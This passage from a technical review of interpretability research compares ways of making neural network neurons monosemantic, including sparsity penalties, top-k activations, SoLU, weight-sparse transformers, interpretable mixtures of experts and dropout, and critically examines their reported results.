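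This example makes the monosemantic neuron look worse than it should. A model with a bias on its output could learn to predict the second token whenever the neuron is off, and its loss would be zero. Bricken and colleagues avoid this problem by using four contexts and letting the model learn what to predict when the neuron is off. A neuron that responds to one context then leaves three possible tokens when it is off, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that responds to two contexts leaves two possible tokens whether it is on or off, so its loss is still slightly lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

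The difference grows with the number of contexts. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common contexts with different next tokens and 100 neurons, of which at most one can be active.

- If each neuron serves one context, the model predicts 100 contexts perfectly and can't distinguish the other 900. Its average loss is 0.9 × ln 900, or 6.12.
- If each neuron serves ten contexts, the model always has ten tokens to choose from. Its loss is ln 10, or 2.30.

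With 1,000 neurons, every context could have its own and the loss would be zero.

### Must the meanings be unrelated?

In these examples every context has a different next token, so it doesn't matter which contexts share a neuron. But in real text, many contexts have similar continuations. For example, four equally common contexts might have the same next token after the first two and a different one after each of the others. If a neuron is on for only the first two, the next token is certain when the neuron is on and has two possibilities when it is off, so the average loss is 0.35. If the neuron is on for only the first and third, there are two possibilities whether it is on or off, so the average loss is 0.69.

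Cross-entropy can therefore favour broad neurons without favouring arbitrary mixtures, which is compatible with Cammarata's view that smaller networks have broader neurons. But people may see no connection between contexts that lead to the same word, as with the neuron that promotes "John" for both the apostle and the password cracker.

Bricken and colleagues tested their argument by training language models with only one active neuron at a time. The neurons were still not cleanly interpretable, and the researchers concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model. They describe these experiments only briefly and give no scores. The experiments also date from 2023, when researchers rated ordinary neurons much lower for interpretability than Cammarata does now. The experiment would be worth repeating to see whether the neurons really combine unrelated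 things.

The argument also helps to explain why sparsity works better in sparse autoencoders, which minimise squared error. If some features are more common than others, a monosemantic unit can reduce squared error more than a polysemantic one. Suppose one context makes up 30% of inputs and another 10%. In the setup above, a neuron for the first alone reduces the average squared error by 0.3, whereas the best neuron for both reduces it by 0.25. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found a similar pattern in toy autoencoders, where many features either had their own dimension or were not represented, depending on their importance.

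### The same loss with different neurons

Training may not find a monosemantic solution even when it is as good as any other. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, and networks with a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons were trained to recover the features by minimizing squared error. Each feature was present in 1/64 of inputs, so each input contained eight features on average.

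To measure monosemanticity, they activated one feature at a time and divided a neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron whose responses were 2 to one feature, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest would score 0.87. They usually called a neuron monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999, a much stricter standard than most audits of real networks use.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached almost the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

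The collision estimate predicts about 128 colliding pairs for 512 features and 1,024 neurons, yet almost every feature in this network had its own neuron. The two toy networks differ in several ways, but the likely reasons are that features often occurred together here and that a ReLU neuron can't represent one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones. Collisions at the start of training can disappear if separating the features lowers the loss.

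### How negative biases select the monosemantic solution

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias blocks weak false signals, as it does with noisy inputs. Here, those signals came from other features that overlapped in the 64 numbers.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They shifted all the initial biases by −1, which left every neuron inactive. An inactive layer gets no gradient, so they also applied weight decay to the biases, which slowly moved them towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched off the decay for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the ordinary loss.

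This produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested, with a similar loss. The exact starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −0.125, which is minus the square root of the feature frequency. With GELU neurons, the method was more delicate and worked best with a starting value close to −1.

A network with negative initial biases was about as monosemantic as the best of several networks trained with different strengths of L1 penalty on the activations, and its task loss was comparable or slightly lower. The L1 penalty changes the loss, so a strong penalty makes the network worse at its task and a weak one leaves more polysemantic neurons. Negative initial biases change only the path that training takes. The difficulty is choosing how fast they decay, because fast decay gives more polysemantic solutions and slow decay makes training take longer. Researchers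 could also use both methods in the same network.

The steered networks kept about one more polysemantic neuron than they had inputs: about 65 for 64 inputs, 33 for 32, and 130 for 128. Together, these neurons added a small amount to each output in proportion to the feature's strength. This improved the estimates because the network could never be certain that a feature was absent. Each neuron would look uninterpretable on its own, although the group's function is simple.

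Some features had two monosemantic neurons with different roles. One ignored weak signals, and the other adjusted the estimate for strong ones. A redundancy score would count them as duplicates because they respond to the same feature.

### Which findings should carry over to large models?

The cross-entropy argument is most likely to apply to large language models, which are trained with that loss and process far more contexts than they have neurons. However, it is strongest when only one neuron is active. When several are active, a neuron for "France" and a neuron for "capital cities" can together identify Paris, so the prediction can be precise even if each neuron is broad. This suggests that a moderate sparsity penalty could make neurons clearer, while a very strong one could make them less clear by leaving fewer active neurons to distinguish contexts.

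It is harder to predict how common chance collisions would be. Lecomte and colleagues' toy network used an L1 penalty to concentrate each feature on one neuron, but language models rarely have such a penalty. Lecomte and colleagues also acknowledge in their preliminary report that nonlinearities may behave differently. One test would be to train the same model from several random starts. Chance collisions should join different features each time, whereas mixtures that reduce the loss or reflect a real similarity should tend to recur.

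Jermyn and colleagues' result probably generalizes in part. Training with noisy inputs also produced negative biases and sparse neurons, so the mechanism is not confined to one toy task. But the claim that monosemanticity doesn't increase the loss depends on having enough neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons for the 512 features, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss, and they did better only with more than 512 neurons. Monosemantic neurons also became rarer as more features were present at once, and almost none remained when about 128 features were active on average.

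Their use of squared error is another limitation, because it removes the pressure toward neurons with several meanings that Bricken and colleagues found in language models. Jermyn and Schiefer helped write the paper reporting that finding, *Towards Monosemanticity*, a year later.

In a large model, the negative biases could also decay too early. When the toy network had to compute absolute values, a harder task, negative initial biases were not enough, because they rose too quickly unless the researchers slowed the decay or used a high learning rate. A language model learns common features early and rare ones much later, by which time the biases may have lost their effect. Jermyn and colleagues suggest a continuing penalty that pulls biases towards a negative value. In their preliminary tests, this gave more monosemantic networks than starting the biases at zero. Input noise could have a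 similar effect, since it favours negative biases for as long as it is present.

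## Does building sparsity into the network work better than a penalty?

In the few direct comparisons so far, fixing the number of active neurons or connections in the network's design has worked about as well as a sparsity penalty or slightly better. Researchers also don't have to search for a penalty coefficient that makes the network as sparse as they want. But limiting active neurons or connections doesn't guarantee that a neuron has one meaning.

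The two limits also serve different goals. A neuron that responds only to legal text has one meaning even if it connects to thousands of others, while a neuron with just two incoming connections can have two meanings if each carries a different feature.

### Keeping only the largest activations

A top-k layer computes each neuron's total *z*ⱼ as usual, then keeps the *k* largest:

$$a_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

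If four neurons have totals of 2, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 and *k* is 2, their activations are 2, 1.2, 0 and 0. In the earlier example, an L1 penalty reduced an activation of 2 to 1.5. Top-k leaves it at 2, because the rule depends only on the order of the totals and adds nothing to the loss. There is also no penalty that rescaling could reduce.

The gradient passes unchanged through the neurons that the rule keeps. The other neurons get no gradient on that input, because totals of 0.9 and 0.8 both give an activation of zero. The gradient therefore doesn't show whether raising the third neuron's total above 1.2 would have improved the prediction.

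Top-k can leave neurons dead because a neuron that misses the top *k* on every input gets no gradient. It stays dead unless its inputs change or the other neurons' totals fall. Unlike a ReLU neuron, which dies only if its total is never positive, a top-k neuron can die with large positive totals if other neurons' totals are always larger. Small initial differences between neurons can also grow, because training improves the ones that rank highest.

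Fixing the number of active neurons also has a drawback. Top-k uses the same number on every token, whereas Cetin and colleagues' penalised language models could use far more neurons on some tokens than on others. When an input has more than *k* features, training therefore favours merging some of them, as Mencattini and colleagues found in sparse autoencoders.

Top-k gave more faithful rules than one of the two penalties in Kasioumis and colleagues' image classifiers, but the researchers did not score the meanings of individual neurons. A fair comparison between top-k and L1 requires training the same model both ways, as in a test on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

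### SoLU: making neurons compete

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is a less abrupt form of competition between neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed it at Anthropic to give language models more interpretable neurons. It multiplies each neuron's total by a share that depends on all the totals in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_j = z_j\,\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

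The shares add up to 1, and the largest totals get most of that. For example, the totals (4, 1, 4, 1) have exponentials of 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 114.6. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a share of 0.476 for each 4 and 0.024 for each 1. Multiplying each total by its share gives activations of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). This increases the ratio of the large values to the small ones from 4 to about 80.

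SoLU also favours features that line up with single neurons. Suppose one feature gives a single neuron in an eight-neuron layer a total input of 4, while another gives four of the neurons a total input of 2 each. Both vectors have a length of 4 before SoLU, but afterwards the first has a length of 3.55 and the second 0.88. This creates pressure during training to concentrate important features in single neurons.

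On its own, SoLU made the models perform only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the average activation in the layer and divides by the standard deviation. With LayerNorm, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

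#### What the raters found

At each of five model sizes, some of the paper's authors rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

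In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary neurons. With 240 neurons of each kind, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. With only 60 neurons from each model, that difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer to understand, but did not test this.

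Some of the improvement came from the extra LayerNorm. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. The raters had different standards. One was less willing to ignore weak activations and judged about 20% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the other two raters judged about 40% and 60% interpretable.

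#### How LayerNorm can let features back in

The step that restored performance may also have restored the features that SoLU suppressed. Multiplying a whole vector by a positive number doesn't change the output of LayerNorm, so a pattern that SoLU has made small becomes large again. Here are the two features from the eight-neuron example:

| | Feature on one neuron | Feature on four neurons |
|---|---|---|
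| Length before SoLU | 4 | 4 |
| Length after SoLU | 3.55 | 0.88 |
| Length after LayerNorm | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The raters looked at activations before LayerNorm, where the second feature is easy to miss. After LayerNorm, the next layer receives both features at the same strength when each occurs alone. A feature with its own neuron still dominates a hidden feature present at the same time, because LayerNorm rescales the whole layer together. The hidden features therefore matter most when no feature with its own neuron is active.

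One author checked whether SoLU hides features instead of removing them, using a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", mainly in phrases about parts of the body. He sorted about 1,000 examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, not blind, and covered only one neuron, but the result is consistent with SoLU hiding features. If so, an auditor could feel more confident about a SoLU model while missing more of what it does.

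Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand neurons in the first MLP layer that they could not understand before. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the ratings. A neuron's strong activations turned out to be a poor guide to whether it had one meaning overall, especially once researchers tried to make those activations cleaner. Anthropic's researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, and Bricken and colleagues examined the full range of activations in 2023.

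### Keeping most weights at zero

SoLU and top-k limit activity, but a neuron can still have thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code, and in the sparsest model, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. A zero weight still received a gradient, so it could replace a surviving weight if the next update made it the larger of the two. The models started dense and became sparser over the first half of training, or longer for the largest and sparsest models. To limit dead neurons, they usually left every neuron at least four nonzero weights.

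This is a top-k rule for weights, and the researchers compared it with a penalty based on an estimate of the number of nonzero weights. On a toy language task, the penalty gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties often switched off all the weights, so they had to stop the penalty from pushing below a set level. The comparison favours building sparsity in, but it concerns prediction quality rather than interpretability.

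Limiting the number of connections could indirectly encourage neurons to have single meanings. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so a tight limit favors keeping the concept in one place. However, the models also used a top-k rule that kept only the largest quarter of activations at each location, ranked by absolute value. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between circuit size and loss, but too much made it worse. The results therefore reflect sparsity in both connections and activations.

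#### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they attached a switch to each node (a neuron or another single number inside the model). Turning a switch off held the node at its average value from the training data. They then kept the weights fixed and trained the switches to use as few nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

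Circuits in a sparse model were, on average, about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the corresponding task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on both single and double opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could plausibly trace these connections without knowing the task in advance.

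A second circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The sparse model did make this error, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction is better evidence that they understood the circuit than the circuit's small size.

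But having few connections did not always give a neuron a single meaning. Only some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. The researchers did not score a random sample of neurons against a dense baseline, so the sixteenfold difference measures circuit size, not how many neurons have a single meaning.

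#### What happens as the models grow

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. A wider model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training improved predictions but generally enlarged the circuits.

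The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an H100 chip, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the other units perform about 60 trillion. Better software and fewer dead neurons would help, but Gao and colleagues do not expect these models to match the most capable ones.

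They therefore also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that a small sparse model might help explain one behaviour of a dense model without replacing it.

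### Are the small circuits real?

A small circuit can solve its task without showing how the original model solves it. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested this with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ended in a question mark, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was smaller.

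The replication then used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took fewer nodes, about 10.

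Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong because they had kept this shortcut, which could not account for the full model's behaviour. Some nodes also changed meaning during pruning, including one that was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

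These tests set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average. The replication's author says that using averages might give more faithful circuits but would require about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. The criticism also applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. Someone would need to repeat the comparison with a stricter method to find out whether the sixteenfold advantage holds. One such method, suggested in the discussion of the post, is to remove random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, which makes it harder for errors to cancel out.

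Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when each individual weight matters, so they don't have to choose a task. They set a weight to zero, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule for those tokens. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies repairs at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25%. A rule that covers more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

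| Model | Weights passing on one new set of text | Weights passing reliably on ten sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they have the same design. Weights in dense models tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to measure, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. This is good evidence that weight sparsity makes individual connections easier to interpret. But at least 85% of the surviving weights failed the strictest test, and a rule for one connection doesn't establish what the neurons at either end mean.

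### Mixtures of experts designed for interpretability

Mixture-of-experts models have a kind of sparsity that suits modern chips better, because most experts are inactive on any one token but the weights within each expert can stay dense. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared experts with ordinary MLP layers using sparse probing, which tests how well a few neurons can identify a property of the text. Neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic, especially when the router chose a smaller share of the experts. Whole experts also specialised in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology.

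*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, a design that aims for neurons with one meaning each. It makes activations sparse inside each expert and routes tokens to the experts whose activations are sparsest. On chess and ordinary text, Yang and colleagues report performance comparable to that of dense models and much better interpretability.

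*Mixture of Wide Experts* (MoWE; Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead limits where experts can write. In a standard mixture of experts, every selected expert can add to all the coordinates of the residual stream, so the outputs of experts with different specialities still mix. MoWE gives each of its 768 experts its own coordinate. The router selects 38 experts per token, and each one reads the whole residual stream, passes it through eight hidden neurons, and writes a single number to its coordinate.

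A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages that strongly activated it, then scored how well the description fitted 20 new ones. Vague descriptions fit almost any passage, so the researchers also tested descriptions borrowed from other coordinates. If a coordinate's own description scores *r* and a borrowed one scores *q*, the specificity is (*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

| Model | Own description | Borrowed description | Specificity | Specificity after rotation | Prediction loss |
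|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard mixture | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 | 2.220 |
| MoWE | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 2.417 |

MoWE's descriptions fitted their own coordinates about as well as the other models' descriptions did. MoWE had an advantage because its coordinates differed more from one another, so descriptions borrowed from other coordinates fitted much worse. Rotating the coordinates removed most of this advantage, which means the meanings were aligned with MoWE's own axes. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model scored 0.489, slightly below MoWE's original coordinates.

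Mankash and colleagues attribute the improvement to the separate outputs, but sparse outputs alone might account for some of it. On a given token, only 38 of MoWE's 768 coordinates receive anything from the experts, while the other two designs can write to all of them. The interpretability scores also come from one trained model of each kind and an automated judge.

MoWE predicted text slightly better than a dense model that used about the same amount of computation per token, but clearly worse than the standard mixture. The standard mixture used 3.3% more computation per token and had about a third more weights, so the comparison is not exact. Still, separating the outputs probably reduced the benefit of using experts.

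The dense model's score is also a weak baseline for neurons, because these coordinates are the outputs of an MLP layer, where nothing in an ordinary model favours one set of axes. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from such outputs were about 100 times larger than those built from hidden neurons. Mankash and colleagues did not score the dense model's hidden neurons or the eight neurons inside each MoWE expert. Each of those eight writes to a single coordinate, so it has very few outgoing connections, but it may still have several meanings.

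## What happens when noise and sparsity penalties are tested in the same model?

Dreyer and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained four image classifiers with dropout and with an L1 penalty, and scored the neurons in the same way. The L1 penalty made neurons clearer in all four networks, while dropout did so in only two and also made the neurons in those two more redundant. But they tried only one strength of each method and gave no accuracy figures for these networks, so L1 may have had a larger effect partly because it was applied more strongly.

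### Dropout and L1 in four image classifiers

Two of the networks were ResNets, and two were versions of VGG-13, an older design. Only one of the VGG-13s used batch normalisation (BN), which rescales each neuron's totals to a standard mean and spread. Dreyer and colleagues trained all four networks for 100 epochs on a small part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They describe this part as 13 animal and 13 object classes, although their list contains 37 names.

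For dropout, they set a random 40% of neurons to zero during training. For L1, they penalised the activations in the second-to-last layer with a coefficient of 80. They never combined the two methods. Both times, they scored the second-to-last layer using the 50 images that activated each neuron most strongly. The table gives average scores in percent, first without and then with each method. Higher is better for clarity, and lower is better for the other two scores.

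| Network | Score | Dropout | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Clarity | 45.0 → 44.0 | 45.0 → 60.2 |
| | Polysemanticity | 91.9 → 92.3 | 91.5 → 67.0 |
| | Redundancy | 84.3 → 83.4 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Clarity | 47.1 → 47.9 | 47.7 → 56.4 |
| | Polysemanticity | 89.6 → 89.9 | 89.3 → 87.7 |
| | Redundancy | 88.9 → 89.6 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | Clarity | 41.8 → 47.1 | 41.8 → 52.1 |
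| | Polysemanticity | 83.3 → 83.7 | 83.3 → 83.2 |
| | Redundancy | 81.6 → 85.1 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with BN | Clarity | 35.5 → 39.6 | 35.6 → 48.0 |
| | Polysemanticity | 84.7 → 78.4 | 84.8 → 71.8 |
| | Redundancy | 79.1 → 81.6 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

L1 raised clarity by 9 to 15 points. Dropout raised it by 4 or 5 points in the VGG networks and changed it by no more than a point in the ResNets. According to the paper's main text, L1 improved every aspect measured. That is slightly too strong, because redundancy rose in the VGG-13 with batch normalisation and polysemanticity barely changed in the VGG-13 without it.

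Redundancy rose with dropout, which fits the earlier argument that dropout encourages copies. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* found the same effect with a different measure, the amount of the same information that several units each carry. Networks trained with dropout also lost much less performance when damaged.

It is less obvious why dropout would make neurons clearer. Dreyer and colleagues observed that neurons in the VGG-13 became more specific to one class with dropout. One neuron in the ordinary network responded to both feathers and sunsets, while the most similar neuron in the dropout network responded only to flamingo feathers. This kind of specificity raises a neuron's clarity score. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per class, so if they used it, the top 50 examples for a perfect flamingo detector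 would all be flamingos. A neuron that responded to feathers on any bird would also have one meaning, but its top examples would be more varied and its clarity probably lower.

Where dropout is applied could matter too. In the AlexNet experiments, dropout seemed to help the layer before it and harm the layer it applied to. Dreyer and colleagues do not say which layers had dropout, so their result is hard to compare with the earlier ones.

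### An unusual L1 penalty

The penalty in this experiment differs from the standard one because it divides by the number of active neurons:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{k^+}\sum_i |a_i|$$

Here *k*⁺ is the number of neurons in the layer with a nonzero activation. The gradient on each active neuron is therefore *λ*/*k*⁺. With *λ* = 80, this is 0.2 if 400 neurons are active and 2 if 40 are. The penalty pushes each active neuron down harder as the layer becomes sparser, whereas the push from a standard L1 penalty stays the same. This could make it more likely than L1 to kill neurons late in training.

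The size of the penalty is also a poor measure of sparsity. If two neurons have activations of 2 and 0.2, their average is 1.1. Switching off the weaker one raises the average over active neurons to 2, so the penalty increases even though the layer has become sparser. Training still pushes the weaker neuron towards zero, because the number of active neurons has no gradient.

As with other L1 penalties, the network could have reduced this one by shrinking its activations without making them sparser. That can't explain the rise in clarity, though, because shrinking all of a neuron's activations by the same factor doesn't change which images activate it most.

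### Could dead neurons explain the improvement?

Dreyer and colleagues excluded neurons whose contribution to a prediction never exceeded 0.5% on any test image. This excluded both dead neurons and live ones with little influence. They do not report how many neurons they excluded from each network, so some of the rise in average clarity could have come from unclear neurons dying.

Redundancy is even more sensitive to this problem because it depends on each neuron's closest match. Suppose a layer has 20 neurons in 10 pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 between pairs. Redundancy is 0.9, but if one neuron in each pair dies, it falls to 0.3 even though the remaining neurons have not changed. The fall from 84.4% to 44.8% in ResNet-34 could therefore mean that L1 produced more varied neurons, or that it left fewer live ones. Having fewer live neurons might still be useful,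 since an auditor would have fewer duplicates to examine, but the layer would not represent any more features.

### Why did polysemanticity change so little?

In VGG-13, L1 raised clarity by 10 points but left polysemanticity almost unchanged. One possible reason is that a single unusual image can produce a high polysemanticity score, since the score compares two groups of images regardless of how many are in each.

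Suppose 49 of a neuron's 50 top images show flamingos, with a similarity of 0.5 between any two, and the last image has a similarity of 0.05 to all the others. If the clustering puts the odd image in its own group, the flamingo vectors have a sum of length

$$\sqrt{49 + 49\times 48\times 0.5} = 35$$

The similarity between the two groups is then 49 × 0.05/35 = 0.07, so the polysemanticity score is 0.93. Clarity is 0.48. These numbers are close to the averages for the ordinary ResNets, although most people would say the neuron has one meaning. If the similarity among the flamingo pictures increased to 0.6, clarity would rise to 0.58 and polysemanticity would stay at about 0.94.

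Two equally large groups of unrelated images could produce similar averages, so the averages don't show that most neurons in the experiment had just one odd image. Reporting the size of the smaller group would distinguish these cases.

### Other training choices had effects of similar size

The same paper also tested several ordinary training choices, whose effects can be compared with those of dropout and L1. Data augmentation, which randomly cropped and flipped the training images, raised VGG-13's clarity from 34.3% to 41.8%, a gain of 7.5 points and more than dropout gave. In the other three networks, augmentation changed clarity by two points or less. Random crops and flips also add randomness to the inputs, though it is more structured than Gaussian noise.

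Making the task harder raised ResNet-50's clarity more than L1 did. Clarity was 29.8% when the network only had to distinguish animals from objects and 44.3% when it had to recognise each class, a difference of 14.5 points. The finer labels presumably led neurons to respond to particular kinds of animal or object.

In a longer run, ResNet-50's clarity also fell with more training, from 51.2% at epoch 39 to 43.5% at epoch 79. A method that slowed training could therefore seem to improve this network simply because the researchers measured it at an earlier stage of learning.

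The ordinary ResNet-50 appears in four of the paper's comparisons with what seem to be the same settings, and its clarity was 44.3%, 44.9%, 47.1% and 47.7%. Differences of two or three points in this network therefore don't mean much. The 8.7-point gain from L1 is clearly larger than this variation, but the 0.8-point gain from dropout is within it. The main figure's error bars for dropout come from eight training runs per setting, but the tables don't give standard errors.

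Architecture could matter more than any of these choices. Cammarata says the design improvements that made his last layers easy to interpret required no change in model size or training data. A study that added a sparsity penalty and changed the architecture at the same time could easily overstate the penalty's effect.

### Sparsity methods on children's stories

*Training for Interpretability*, an essay on a personal blog, compares several sparsity methods in one small language model. It doesn't test noise, so it can only help in choosing between forms of sparsity. It also hasn't been peer reviewed, unlike the SemanticLens paper, which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute behind it.

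The model had six layers and about 30 million parameters, and the author trained each version once on TinyStories for 50,000 steps. The experiment included an L1 penalty, top-k activations, and two other penalties.

- An entropy penalty discouraged neurons from being active across many categories of context.
- A decorrelation penalty discouraged different neurons from having similar patterns of activity.

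The author measured polysemanticity with the same kind of entropy. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the prediction loss, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of 20 randomly chosen neurons that the author judged to have one meaning, based on each neuron's top ten examples.

| Method | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity | Neurons with one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.8 | – | 25% |
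| Top-k, keeping 10% | 20.5 | −30% | 45% |
| Entropy penalty | about 20.3 | −20% | 35% |
| L1 penalty | about 22.8 | −5% | not given |
| Decorrelation penalty | about 21.3 | +15% | 20% |

Top-k did best, with a perplexity only 3.5% worse than the ordinary model's. The entropy penalty also did fairly well, but it trained the network on the same quantity that the author then measured. Its result on the 20 neurons is more independent, though it had only seven clear neurons instead of five, while top-k had nine. Differences of two or four neurons could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

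#### Was top-k really better than L1?

About 60% of the neurons were active on each input with L1 and at most 10% with top-k, compared with about 85% in the ordinary model. Top-k may have done better because it made the network much sparser, so a test of the methods themselves would need to compare them at similar levels of sparsity.

L1 also performed unusually badly, raising the prediction loss by about 0.14 while removing only about a quarter of the activity. Cetin and colleagues' L1 penalty removed nearly all of the activity for a much smaller rise in loss. Their model was much larger and used ReLU, whereas the standard GPT-2 design uses GELU, which rarely outputs exact zeros. If the TinyStories model kept GELU, L1 would have shrunk activations without turning many neurons fully off. The author similarly describes the neurons as becoming quieter without becoming more specialised.

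Dead neurons make the top-k result uncertain too. About 35% of the neurons in the top-k model were never active on the validation data, and it is unclear from the essay how they were treated in the average. If they were counted as having zero entropy, they alone could have lowered the average by about 35%, more than the reported improvement. Leaving them out could also have lowered the average if the neurons that died would otherwise have been the most polysemantic.

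The 20 neurons the author inspected were probably all live, because a dead neuron has no activating examples. If so, the 45% of live neurons that were readable would be about 29% of all neurons in the top-k model, compared with 25% in the ordinary model if it had no dead neurons. Top-k may have made the typical live neuron easier to read while adding few readable neurons to the network.

The author also trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models. The top-k model's activations needed fewer autoencoder features, but their reconstructions had a larger squared error. The author suggests that the sparse activations still contained entangled features. A simpler explanation could be the scale of the activations, because doubling every activation quadruples the squared error even if the reconstruction is just as good in relative terms. Dividing the error by the variance of the activations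 would remove this effect.

#### Why did decorrelation backfire?

At the setting in the table, the decorrelation penalty reduced the correlation between neurons by about 40%, as intended, but each neuron was active in a wider range of contexts.

Two neurons can be uncorrelated even if each mixes several features. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be independent features with the same variance. If one neuron carries their sum and another carries their difference, the covariance is

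$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2) = \mathrm{Var}(x_1)-\mathrm{Var}(x_2) = 0$$

The penalty is therefore just as low for this pair of neurons as for a pair with one feature each. It can even favour mixing features when two single-feature neurons are naturally correlated. For example, a neuron for dogs and a neuron for cats may both be active in stories about pets, and making one of them also respond to something unrelated could reduce their correlation.

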